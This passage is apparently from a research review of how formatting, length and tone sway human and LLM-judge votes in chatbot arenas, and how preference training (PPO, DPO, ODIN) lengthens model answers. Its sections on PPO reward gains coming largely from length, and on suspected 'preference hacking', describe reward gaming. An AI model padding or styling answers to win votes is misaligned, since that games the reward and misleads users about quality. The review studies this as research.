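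The data do not establish that people become less swayed by bold text once they have read more, because visitors decide for themselves whether to ask another question. Those who continue may have harder problems, may have found both first answers poor, or may be more patient, and any of these could be associated with a weaker preference for bold. Zilinskas and colleagues found almost the same gap when they let the formatting effects differ by subject, so subject is an unlikely explanation, but the others remain possible.

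The bold coefficient may also shrink in longer conversations because of how the study measures formatting. Its counts cover all the answers a voter had seen, and ten extra bold phrases spread over four answers stand out less than ten in one answer. The coefficient could therefore fall even if voters' preferences stayed the same. MATTR is an average, so this dilution would not affect it. But the list coefficient barely moved and the emoji coefficient rose, so dilution cannot explain all the results in the table.

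The researchers suggest an explanation from educational psychology, where "signalling" means marking the important parts of a text with headings, emphasis or pointers. A 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, covering 103 studies and 12,201 participants, found that signalling improved learning on average and reduced reported mental effort. Markdown may help arena voters in a similar way. A voter who has seen only one answer from each model has little information to judge by, and visible structure helps them find the main points. After several questions, the voter also knows how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections, so bold text adds less.

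Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge that the learning research does not predict this decline. The closest factor the meta-analysis tested was learners' prior knowledge, which made no detectable difference to the effect of signals. The extension to conversations is Zilinskas and colleagues' own hypothesis.

They propose an experiment that would keep the content of answers fixed, add or remove formatting at random, and measure how much the formatting changes votes after one question and after several. It could also record scrolling and reading time, with consent, to see whether formatting guides attention. But if visitors chose when to stop, a difference between the effects after one question and after several could reflect who continues. A cleaner test would also assign the number of questions at random.

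### Coding, writing and translation

Code blocks have almost no effect in the pooled regression because their effect varies with the task. Zilinskas and colleagues used a list of French keywords to sort the opening prompts into ten types. A one-unit lead in code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% in coding battles but lowered them by 6.1% in writing tasks, as one might expect when part of a requested letter appears in a code block. In translation it raised the odds by 23.2%, perhaps because a block separates the translated text from the model's comments.

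Bold helped in eight of the nine task types the researchers reported, most in advice (+38.9%) and summaries (+34.7%). The estimate for translation was −11.8%, but the uncertainty range included zero. By subject, the estimates ranged from +63.7% for politics to +15.0% for education, but the order is unreliable because the smaller subjects have few battles.

The keyword method is crude and unvalidated on these data, and it left about a third of the prompts in an "other" category. The difference between coding and writing is still plausible, and it would matter for a leaderboard, because subtracting an average effect close to zero would leave the benefit in coding and the penalty in writing almost unchanged.

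### Adjusted rankings and capability benchmarks

Correcting for formatting alone leaves the French ranking broadly intact, with a correlation of 0.985 between the models' scores before and after, but some models move a long way. Two models from the French company Mistral fall, mistral-large-2512 from third to 24th and mistral-small-2603 from ninth to 33rd, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rises from 45th to 27th. When the correction also covers length and language, 36 of the 116 models move by ten ranks or more.

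Compar:IA's own leaderboard uses style control by default, and the effect there is even larger. On 27 July 2026, turning the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Expecting GPT-5.3 to lead makes the adjusted list more believable, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this expectation cannot validate the correction because it comes from earlier beliefs and other tests.

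They therefore compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that do not depend on arena votes. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score, and the others cover science questions, mathematics, puzzles, coding and general tasks. For each benchmark, the researchers matched exact model versions and calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they have no relation.

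| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw votes | Formatting control | Formatting, length and language control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
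| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowers the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but each drop could be due to chance. For the Epoch index, the plausible change runs from −0.079 to +0.054, so a modest improvement is possible. The seven results are also not independent, since many models appear in several rows.

The fuller correction lowers the Epoch correlation by 0.081, with a plausible range from −0.199 to +0.005. This result is not conclusive either, but it weakly suggests that length and vocabulary carry some information about ability. Aider Polyglot, a coding test with ten matched models, is the only test where the correlation rises.

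The comparison leaves out the most striking cases, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, because neither had a matching Epoch score. Two models from the live leaderboard did, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (154.90) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (140.33). Flash ranked above Pro both on raw votes (fifth against 15th) and after style control (12th against 27th), even though its Epoch score is lower.

A mismatch with benchmarks does not prove that the correction is wrong. The benchmarks mostly test hard problems with definite answers, whereas people on Compar:IA also ask about recipes, careers and politics. A correction could make the ranking a better measure of how useful everyday answers are without bringing it closer to the results of a mathematics test. But the results remove one reason to trust the adjusted ranking, the assumption that correcting for presentation must make it a better measure of ability.

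The researchers also compared the French rankings with Arena's. Controlling for formatting raised the correlation slightly in all four comparisons, though the increases could again be due to chance. The largest, 0.040 and 0.072, were against Arena's style-controlled rankings. Two rankings adjusted for similar features should agree more, so these gains provide little evidence about which ranking is better.

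### Bias removed or quality removed

The correction may remove a bias toward formatted answers, or it may remove part of what makes well-organised answers good. Zilinskas and colleagues ran three checks that could have distinguished between these explanations, but none did.

They first checked whether popular models format more, and found a correlation of 0.60 between a model's average formatting and its raw score. This could be because voters are biased toward heavy formatting, or because good models also lay out their answers well. The score is not an independent measure of quality, since it comes from the same votes as the formatting coefficients. After style control, the correlation is still 0.46.

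They split the models into three tiers by raw score. The effect of bold was +20.3% in the bottom tier, +12.2% in the middle and +13.5% at the top. It may be largest in the bottom tier because voters rely on appearance when neither answer is good. Alternatively, a weak model that structures its answer may have understood the question better than one that does not.

Finally, they found that the models that use the most formatting lose the most points from the correction, with a correlation of −0.98. This confirms that the arithmetic works as intended, but the correlation would look the same whether or not the lost points were deserved.

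The researchers recommend that arenas publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side and describe the adjustment as a choice. They also recommend that arenas randomly vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers. Experiments of this kind have been run outside the arenas, and they measure the effect of formatting more directly than any regression on past votes.

### The same measure in other arenas

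The French percentages cannot be compared directly with Arena's coefficients because they use different units. Arena uses the relative difference between the answers, and Zilinskas and colleagues use the raw difference. One bold phrase against none is therefore the largest possible lead on Arena's measure and a very small one on theirs. In August 2024 Arena's bold coefficient was 0.019, or about 1.9% higher odds, against 11.0% at Compar:IA, but this does not mean that French voters care almost six times as much about bold.

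The choice of measure also matters for length. French voters rewarded extra length far more when answers were short, so Arena's relative measure probably matches their behaviour better, and the raw measure may understate the effect of length. Zilinskas and colleagues also drop ties, whereas Arena counts each tie as half a win for each model, which tends to pull its coefficients toward zero.

Two other studies do use the relative measure. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) analysed 30,000 Chatbot Arena battles from 2024 in which people had uploaded an image. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same starting point, then asked people at a conference and online to compare the models. Two rounds of voting in October 2026 produced 795 and 1,096 usable votes. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

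| Feature | Image battles, 2024 | Agent-trained models, round one | Agent-trained models, round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.27 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | −0.02 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | −0.01 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.05 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The image battles closely match Arena's text battles, where length had an effect of 0.249 and no formatting feature exceeded 0.031. The results for the agent-trained models are similar on length, within a wide margin, but differ on formatting. Lists mattered clearly more than on Arena in both rounds, and the sizeable effect of bold disappeared within days. With so few votes, a regression can easily attribute one feature's effect to another that tends to appear with it, so the separate formatting estimates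 are not very reliable.

In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. These shares do not account for model strength. The lowest-rated model also gave very short answers, with a median of 473 characters. Controlling for style raised its score by 91 points, but it stayed last.

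Huang and colleagues use a formula that follows Arena's method and expresses the style terms in natural-log units. This supports the smaller reading of Arena's length coefficient, about 43 points per unit rather than 100.

In the image battles, the effect of length varied with the question. The length coefficient was 0.46 for captioning, where people asked only for a description of a picture, 0.36 for creative writing, and about 0.2 for homework and coding. Captioning was also among the categories where style control changed the ranking of models most. Chou and colleagues suspected that most models could already identify what was in a picture, so voters had two acceptable descriptions and chose on style. The votes fit this account, since people marked both answers as bad in 11% of captioning battles and 31% of homework battles. But a longer caption can also describe more of the picture, which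 voters could reasonably want.

Chou and colleagues also included the number of named people, places and things in an answer, which is closer to content than to presentation. Answers that named more things won more often, with a coefficient of 0.13 overall and 0.25 when the question asked the model to identify something. Naming things is the task in those questions, so a leaderboard that treated this feature as style would penalise models for doing what people asked.

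They also noticed that InternVL2, an open image model, and Reka Flash dropped sharply under style control and wrote unusually long answers for models of their class. They raised the possibility of "preference hacking", meaning that developers had trained the models to write long or tidy answers because voters like them. Long answers alone are weak evidence for this, because they do not show how or why the developers trained the models as they did.

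### Showdown and the models without markdown

In September 2025, Scale AI reported how each control changed the ranking in its Showdown arena, but it published no style coefficients. Like the French study, it used raw differences, so an extra 500 tokens counted the same whether the other response had 50 tokens or 2,000.

Its voters also differed. Scale AI verified each user and allowed one account per person. The median age was 31, and nearly 89% had a college education or were in college. People with fewer than 20 battles cast about 95% of the votes, so a few heavy users cannot have produced the preference for length. Compar:IA has no user identifiers, and Zilinskas and colleagues could not rule out this explanation for their own data.

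Controlling for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. The Gemini models dropped the most because they wrote the longest answers. Controlling for markdown moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth and raised the score of the smaller o4-mini, but not its rank.

The interfaces through which Scale AI accessed these two OpenAI models did not consistently return markdown, and Scale AI showed their answers unaltered, without asking the models for formatting. Voters therefore often compared a plain answer from o3 with a formatted answer from a rival. o3 probably ranked low partly because of this setup rather than the quality of its reasoning, so the case for correcting for formatting is stronger here than usual. However, a plain answer can be harder to read, and a user who accessed o3 the same way would have had the same trouble. Scale AI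 acknowledged the formatting problem as a possible confounder and planned to measure it.

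## What people choose when the content is held fixed

An experiment that randomly chooses which answers get formatting can separate the formatting's appeal from the quality of the content, which regressions on past votes can't do. The random choice is unrelated to an answer's quality, so a difference in votes can only come from the formatting or from chance.

Ideally, voters would see one answer in two versions, plain text and markdown, with the same facts in the same order. Bold is easy to add without changing the wording. Lists and headers usually need some rewording, so someone has to check that no facts were added or lost. The two versions could appear side by side, although voters might then guess the purpose of the experiment. An arena could avoid this by removing the formatting from one randomly chosen answer in its ordinary battles. The answers would still differ in quality, but these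 differences would cancel out over enough battles.

The number of battles needed depends on the size of the effect. If voters chose the formatted version 53% of the time, an experiment would need about 2,200 decisive votes for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Arena's August 2024 coefficient for bold implies a win rate of only 50.5% for a one-unit lead, and detecting an effect that small would take nearly 90,000 votes. Arena has enough visitors to run either experiment. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this kind with many human voters, though researchers have run matched pairs on reward models, which can score many answers cheaply.

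*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes an experiment that kept the text of Google's AI-written search summaries unchanged and varied what surrounded it, such as coloured highlighting for uncertain passages or an older search-result layout. The experiment studied trust, but the same method would work for bold text and headers.

### Wu and Aji's flawed answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, deliberately put faults into answers to see which faults lost votes. They took 40 general questions from a public set of 80, leaving out coding, mathematics, estimation, role-play and writing because those need expertise or depend on taste. For each question, GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer, each in versions of about 100 and 50 words.

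One kind of answer was correct. Three other kinds contained one minor factual error, about three minor ones, or about three major ones. For the remaining two kinds, GPT-4 imitated an advanced learner of English who makes spelling mistakes and an intermediate learner who makes grammatical ones. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while the major ones were false claims and bad advice. For example, an answer about dealing with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. GPT-4 sometimes failed to include the errors, so Wu and Aji checked every answer by hand and edited where necessary.

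The study compared each kind of answer with the other eleven on all 40 questions, in both left-right orders, which makes 12 × 11 × 40 = 5,280 comparisons. The crowd was 377 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country served as experts and judged a sample of 200 comparisons. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 were also judges. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, starting from 1000. Each cell below gives the rating of the long version, then the short one.

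| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
| One minor error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
| Several minor errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
| Several major errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
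| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

Wu and Aji's main finding is that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The crowd ratings support the part about length well. A long answer with several major errors rated 55 points above a short correct one, which implies that it would win about 58% of the time. It would still win about 41% of the time against a long correct answer. The evidence on grammar is weaker, because the long answer with major errors rated only ten points above the long ungrammatical one, which is within the margin of error even with 880 comparisons behind each crowd rating.

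Contrary to the headline finding, the experts rated the long answer with major errors 137 points below the short correct one and 216 below the long ungrammatical one. Each rating rests on only about 33 comparisons, so chance could explain the first gap, though probably not the second. Among the LLM judges, GPT-4 rated an answer with several minor errors above a short correct one. It sometimes noticed major errors in an answer and still preferred it to a short correct one.

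Every group of judges preferred the longer version of each kind of answer. The average gap was 93 points for the crowd, or a win rate of about 63%. The multilingual evaluation *PARIKSHA* (2024) reports a similar pattern. When two answers differed by 40 to 100 words, LLM judges chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and people chose it slightly more often. Based on raw choices, Wu and Aji describe their experts as the least drawn to length, but the average gap between long and short answers in the experts' ratings was 154 points, larger than the crowd's. This evidence suggests that education made people better at catching serious errors but did not remove their preference for detail.

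### Crowds and experts

Wu and Aji's crowd workers and experts agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08 between the two groups and 0.51 between the two LLM judges. The Berkeley students agreed with Chatbot Arena's voters far more often, but that test used real battles between models of unequal strength, and its agreement rate, unlike kappa, included agreement by chance. Arena's voters also write their own questions, and probably know more about them than paid workers know about questions someone else chose.

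Wu and Aji's remedy was the Multi-Elo Rating System, which replaces the single verdict with separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language. It worked when GPT-4 was the judge. GPT-4 had rated the long answer with several minor errors 110 points above the short correct one on the single score, but rated it 165 points below on accuracy alone. Crowd workers did not improve. Asked only about accuracy, they rated the long answer with several minor errors at 1036, the short correct one at 963, and a short answer with major errors at 955.

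A likely reason is that people form one impression of an answer and let it affect their other judgments of it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found signs of this when they showed crowd workers an answer that belonged to a different question. The workers marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although they were instructed to judge the facts regardless of the question.

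Hosking and colleagues also varied tone, by giving the models hidden instructions to answer either with authority or with caution. They then checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. The crowd reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The instructions also changed the content, as cautious answers were often shorter and refused the request 24% of the time, compared with 3.5% normally. But the researchers' own checks provide an estimate of the true error rate, so the crowd's extra trust in assertive answers is hard to attribute to better content.

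Crowds and experts also differ on softer qualities such as empathy. In one set of conversations analysed in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts judged some replies dismissive, and in 48% of those cases at least one crowd annotator thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. That figure is high because it takes only one dissenting annotator to count, but the difference is in the same direction as in the other studies.

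### Missing an error is different from liking a list

Wu and Aji's experiment supports the claim that paid workers often fail to penalise false statements. People often cite results like this as proof that voters reward style, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. The twelve kinds of answer did not differ in headers, bold text or lists. They did differ in length, but a 100-word answer usually contains more information than a 50-word one, so even the preference for length was partly a preference about content.

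If voters don't check facts, something else must decide their votes. That could be formatting, detail, a confident tone, or whether the answer addresses the voter's actual problem. Voters can miss every factual error without caring about bold text, and even an expert who catches them all may prefer a list when both answers are correct.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to holding the content fixed. In its second experiment, 179 participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answer to a question stayed the same while the explanation changed. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".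 Every question appeared about equally often in each version, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasoning, where 0.5 is chance. This is good evidence that length can make readers trust an answer more without good reason, at least on questions where they lack the knowledge to judge. It is weaker evidence about arena votes, because participants rated one answer at a time instead of choosing between two.

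Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 model-written solutions to critical-thinking questions, seven of which had a wrong conclusion. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the wrong solutions of medium length, 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Each question had only one solution, so each length group contained only two or three wrong answers, and those in the medium group may simply have been easier to spot. The study suggests only that error detection may not consistently rise or fall with length.

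Tone does not always affect people's ratings either. In *Mind the Style* (2026), some participants talked to a friendly chatbot and others to a direct one. The friendly chatbot averaged 6.16 for helpfulness and 3.79 for preference, and the direct one averaged 5.98 and 3.94. Neither difference was statistically significant. Each participant talked to only one chatbot, whereas an arena shows two styles side by side, which may make differences easier to notice.

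### Matched pairs and sliders

In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of isolating style. First, they searched three existing preference datasets, two of them from Chatbot Arena, for pairs of answers with similar meaning. They kept only single-exchange English questions, excluded mathematics and code, and fitted a regression on nine style features to between 1,000 and 1,500 pairs per dataset. A feature they call presentation raised the odds of winning by 16.0% in one Arena dataset and by 23.7% in MultiPref, the non-Arena dataset, but had no significant effect in the other Arena dataset. Information richness had the largest effect in both Arena datasets, at 68.3% and 88.6%.

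Matching answers by meaning removes pairs in which one answer is plainly about something else. It does not equalise quality, because similarity is calculated from numerical summaries of the text, and these will be nearly identical for two answers that are the same except for a wrong date in one. The richness feature also seems closer to content than to style.

Their second study was an experiment. A language model wrote a baseline answer to each of three questions, then rewrote it in every combination of nine style features at three levels, which gave 59,049 versions in total. Users adjusted one feature at a time with a slider, keeping the others fixed, and stopped at the version they liked best. The design is close to ideal and measures what each person wants, instead of only which of two answers they prefer. But the study had only ten participants, all in Britain and aged 20 to 30, and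 162 usable choices. An experiment with 162 ordinary votes could reliably detect only a preference of about 61% or more. Chevi and colleagues call the study preliminary and advise caution.

The experiments on length and tone show that presentation can change what people believe about an answer. But nobody has collected enough votes to say how often adding headers and bullet points, without changing the content, would lead people to choose an answer.

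### Whose preference the average describes

Chevi and colleagues found hints that style preferences depend on personality. More extraverted users preferred less figurative language, and more neurotic users preferred more of it. The study had only ten participants, too few to establish this, but a much larger study raises the same possibility about arena voters.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied 115 of the 13,383 users in an early release of Chatbot Arena votes, keeping only those who had taken part in at least 25 battles. They ranked the models for each user and compared that ranking with the overall one, counting only models the user had judged. With the Bradley-Terry model, the average correlation was 0.04, and the correlation was below 0.1 for 66 users. With Elo, the average was 0.43. They conclude that one leaderboard misrepresents the preferences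 of most individuals.

Both averages come from the same votes, so a difference that large reflects the method. These users asked 59 different questions on average, spread over about 20 models, so one person judged a typical model only about six times. Bradley-Terry works poorly with so little data. If a model won both of its battles with a user, no finite strength fits those votes best, and the estimate becomes extreme. Elo starts every model at 1000 and here changed its rating by at most 32 points per battle, which keeps the estimates in a sensible range.

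Suppose that the models' true strengths have a standard deviation of 100 Arena points and that a user shares the crowd's taste exactly. By a rough calculation, random variation would still limit that user's expected correlation with the overall ranking to about 0.6 with six battles per model, and to about 0.4 at the minimum of 25 battles. The Elo figure of 0.43 is therefore not far below what perfectly typical users might produce. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differ from zero, but comparing them with those of simulated users who all share the average taste would be more informative.

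They also offer evidence that some of the divergence is real. Predicting a user's ratings from the topics and writing style of their questions gave 35% less error than assuming average taste for Elo ratings, and 12% less for Bradley-Terry ratings. However, they tested this on 18 users and chose the prediction model's design by its results on the same 18, which overstates the improvement. The features describe users' questions, so the study doesn't show whether users differ in how they like answers to look.

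Even so, an average preference may not match any individual voter's. Suppose that 60% of voters choose the formatted version of an answer seven times in ten, and the other 40% choose it three times in ten. Formatting wins 54% of the time, and a regression would show a mild general preference for it, though no voter has a mild preference. Style control would correct too little for the first group and in the wrong direction for the second. Small formatting coefficients like Arena's could mean that voters hardly care about formatting, or equally that they care a lot but disagree. Repeated votes from the same people on matched versions would distinguish these cases.

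### The case for the voters

Voters can have good reasons to prefer an answer for its presentation, since layout affects how well the answer serves their purpose, though much of this research treats that preference as a fault in the voter. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), readers compared fact-checks written by people with fact-checks written by a language model, without knowing that a model was involved. Those who preferred the model's articles praised their clear organisation, and said that they began with the main point and left out unnecessary detail. They described some of the human articles as scattered or convoluted.

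Some content is nearly unusable without markup. *MDEval* (2025), a benchmark of how well models use markdown, counts good structure as a skill. In one of its examples, GPT-4o-mini wrote equations that a web page can display properly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced only plain text. A student who votes for the readable equations is judging the answer well. Research on signalling in learning materials, which Zilinskas and colleagues cite, also suggests that visible structure helps readers.

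The preference for longer answers has a similar defence. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) links their higher win rates to the greater amount of information in them. Wu and Aji's scoring criteria included level of detail, so a judge who preferred the longer of two correct answers was following the instructions.

The defence is strongest for voters who can tell whether the answer is right, and weakest in cases like those Steyvers and colleagues found, where people trusted a longer explanation that had not helped them. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter would have to measure what readers gained from each version, such as how quickly they found a fact, what they remembered, and whether they noticed a planted error. Friedman and colleagues' task could test whether readers notice errors, if far more people judged the same wrong answers in plain text and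 in markdown.

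## Answer length under preference training

Training a model on readers' choices can make its answers longer, whether or not readers benefit from the added length. Length was the first stylistic feature that researchers traced in detail from preference data to trained models, partly because it is easy to count. The early studies, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are small by today's standards, but they show how a mild preference in the data can greatly change a model's answers.

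### Length as the only reward in PPO

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran PPO on three sets of preference data. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers to open questions, judged by humans. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical site Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies and no human judgements. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse. Always choosing the longer answer would match the label in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs.

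The reward models learned a much stronger preference for longer answers than the mild one in the data. Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that already followed instructions.

To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much PPO raised the average reward within each bin. If PPO had only moved answers from short bins to long ones, the average within each bin would not have changed. The table shows how much of the gain remained at equal length, along with several models' win rates against the starting model, as judged by a panel of prompted OpenAI models.

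| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few bins contained answers from both models. A second run, with a heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model, produced more overlap and a share of 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, which left PPO less room to gain reward by lengthening them.

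For the length-only runs, Singhal and colleagues threw away the reward model and used the formula

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns 1, one of 100 tokens earns 0.64, and one of 230 tokens earns 0.53. The formula ignores what the answer is about, yet the policies it produced beat the starting model about as often as the policies trained on human or synthetic preferences.

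The judge probably favored long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the length-only policy's wins. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model made the difference. Repetitive padding would incur a large penalty, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with plausible description. When they removed the penalty on RLCD, the answers grew from 98 to 163 tokens and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%. The length-only experiment suggests that the learned reward models taught the policies little beyond writing more, but it does not show that the extra text was worthless.

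Most attempts to stop answers from growing longer had drawbacks. Penalising length, discarding long answers and strengthening the penalty for drift from the starting model generally gave shorter answers than standard PPO, but they were still longer than the starting model's, and several runs failed to train. Balancing the WebGPT data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, removed the reward model's correlation with length but cut its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation. It worked on Stack, where the new policy averaged 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons with the standard PPO policy, which averaged 257.

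Singhal and colleagues traced the bias toward longer answers to how reward models learn. For most pairs of answers, the two rewards stayed close together throughout training. When the gap was large, the longer answer usually got the higher reward, including in pairs where the shorter answer was labeled as better.

### DPO and answers longer than any in the data

DPO can make answers longer even though it has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested it on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with two sets of human judgements. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers were thus 5% to 8% longer, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as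 long as either kind. Lowering the constant in the DPO formula that limits how far the policy may move made the answers longer still.

Park and colleagues explained the growth in answer length by treating DPO as implicit reward modelling. The implicit reward of an answer is λ × d, where d is the change in the answer's log-probability since training began. This reward had little or no relation to length on the answers in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers that the policy wrote. They concluded that DPO, like PPO, goes wrong on text unlike the training data, where no recorded preferences constrain it.

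Part of that relation probably arises because d is a sum over the tokens of an answer, and each token adds a positive amount on average in text that the policy writes. Longer answers therefore get more implicit reward even if training has changed only the policy's tone. This doesn't affect the finding that length doubled, but the 30% to 46% overstates how well the proposed mechanism explains the doubling.

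Their remedy subtracts α times the answer's length from the reward that the policy should maximise. Following the usual derivation of DPO from there gives a new training rule, which maximises the logarithm of

sigmoid(λ × (d(preferred) − d(rejected)) + α × (length(preferred) − length(rejected)))

Park and colleagues' length term serves the same purpose as the one in Arena's style control, but they choose its coefficient α by hand, while Arena estimates its coefficient from the votes.

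A pair's pull on the policy is proportional to 1 minus the sigmoid. At the start of training both values of d are zero, so with α = 0.01 this factor is 0.50 when the two answers are equally long, 0.27 when the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, and 0.73 when it is 100 tokens shorter. Pairs in which people chose the shorter answer therefore have more effect on the policy.

At the same λ, the rule shortened answers sharply without significantly changing the win rate. At equal average length, Park and colleagues report win rates close to 20% better on the dialogues and 15% better on the summaries. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. The regularised model kept improving for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long.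 These results come from one small model and two datasets, with GPT-4 as judge. A later variant, in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), cut output length by 10% to 40% and improved measured performance.

### ODIN's two reward heads

*ODIN* (2024), by researchers at Nvidia and the University of Maryland, moves the correction into the reward model. An ordinary reward model turns its internal representation of an answer into one number through a final layer, the "head". ODIN has two heads, which produce a quality score Q and a length score S, and it trains their sum to predict the human choice:

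P(first answer preferred) = sigmoid(Q(first) + S(first) − Q(second) − S(second))

A second training term pushes the two scores apart by minimising

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of S with length

A third term pushes the weights of the two heads towards a right angle, so that the heads use different parts of the representation. After training, the developer discards the length head, S, and rewards the policy using only Q. Because S captures the part of human preference that length predicts, the policy is never rewarded for that part. Researchers later applied the same design to bold text and lists.

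The researchers tested ODIN on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The correlation between Q and length was −0.03, and accuracy on held-out pairs was 69.2%, about one point below an ordinary reward model's. When people had preferred the longer answer, the ordinary model agreed with them 86.8% of the time and ODIN 82.4%. When they had preferred the shorter one, the ordinary model agreed 39.3% of the time and ODIN 45.4%, both worse than chance.

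Longer answers won 66% of these test pairs, so the figures imply that the ordinary model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs, and ODIN in about 73%. ODIN still favoured longer answers more often than the human annotators did. The correlation of −0.03 was presumably calculated across answers to different questions, so it can be close to zero even if the model still prefers the longer of two answers to the same question. PPO and best-of-n sampling act on this within-question preference.

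When models were compared at equal average length, GPT-4 scored the ODIN policies higher than policies trained on the ordinary reward model at about 210 tokens and above, even when the ordinary runs had a length penalty and more tuning. Eight college students also favoured the ODIN policies at three matched lengths, on 60 prompts each. Matching lengths is a fairer test than an overall win rate because a policy cannot win just by writing more.

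### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

LLM judges had the same problem as reward models. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark, gives a model 805 instructions and asks GPT-4 Turbo whether its answers are better than a baseline model's. The baseline was also GPT-4 Turbo, so its own win rate was 50% by definition. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* reports that this win rate fell to 22.9% when GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

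The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

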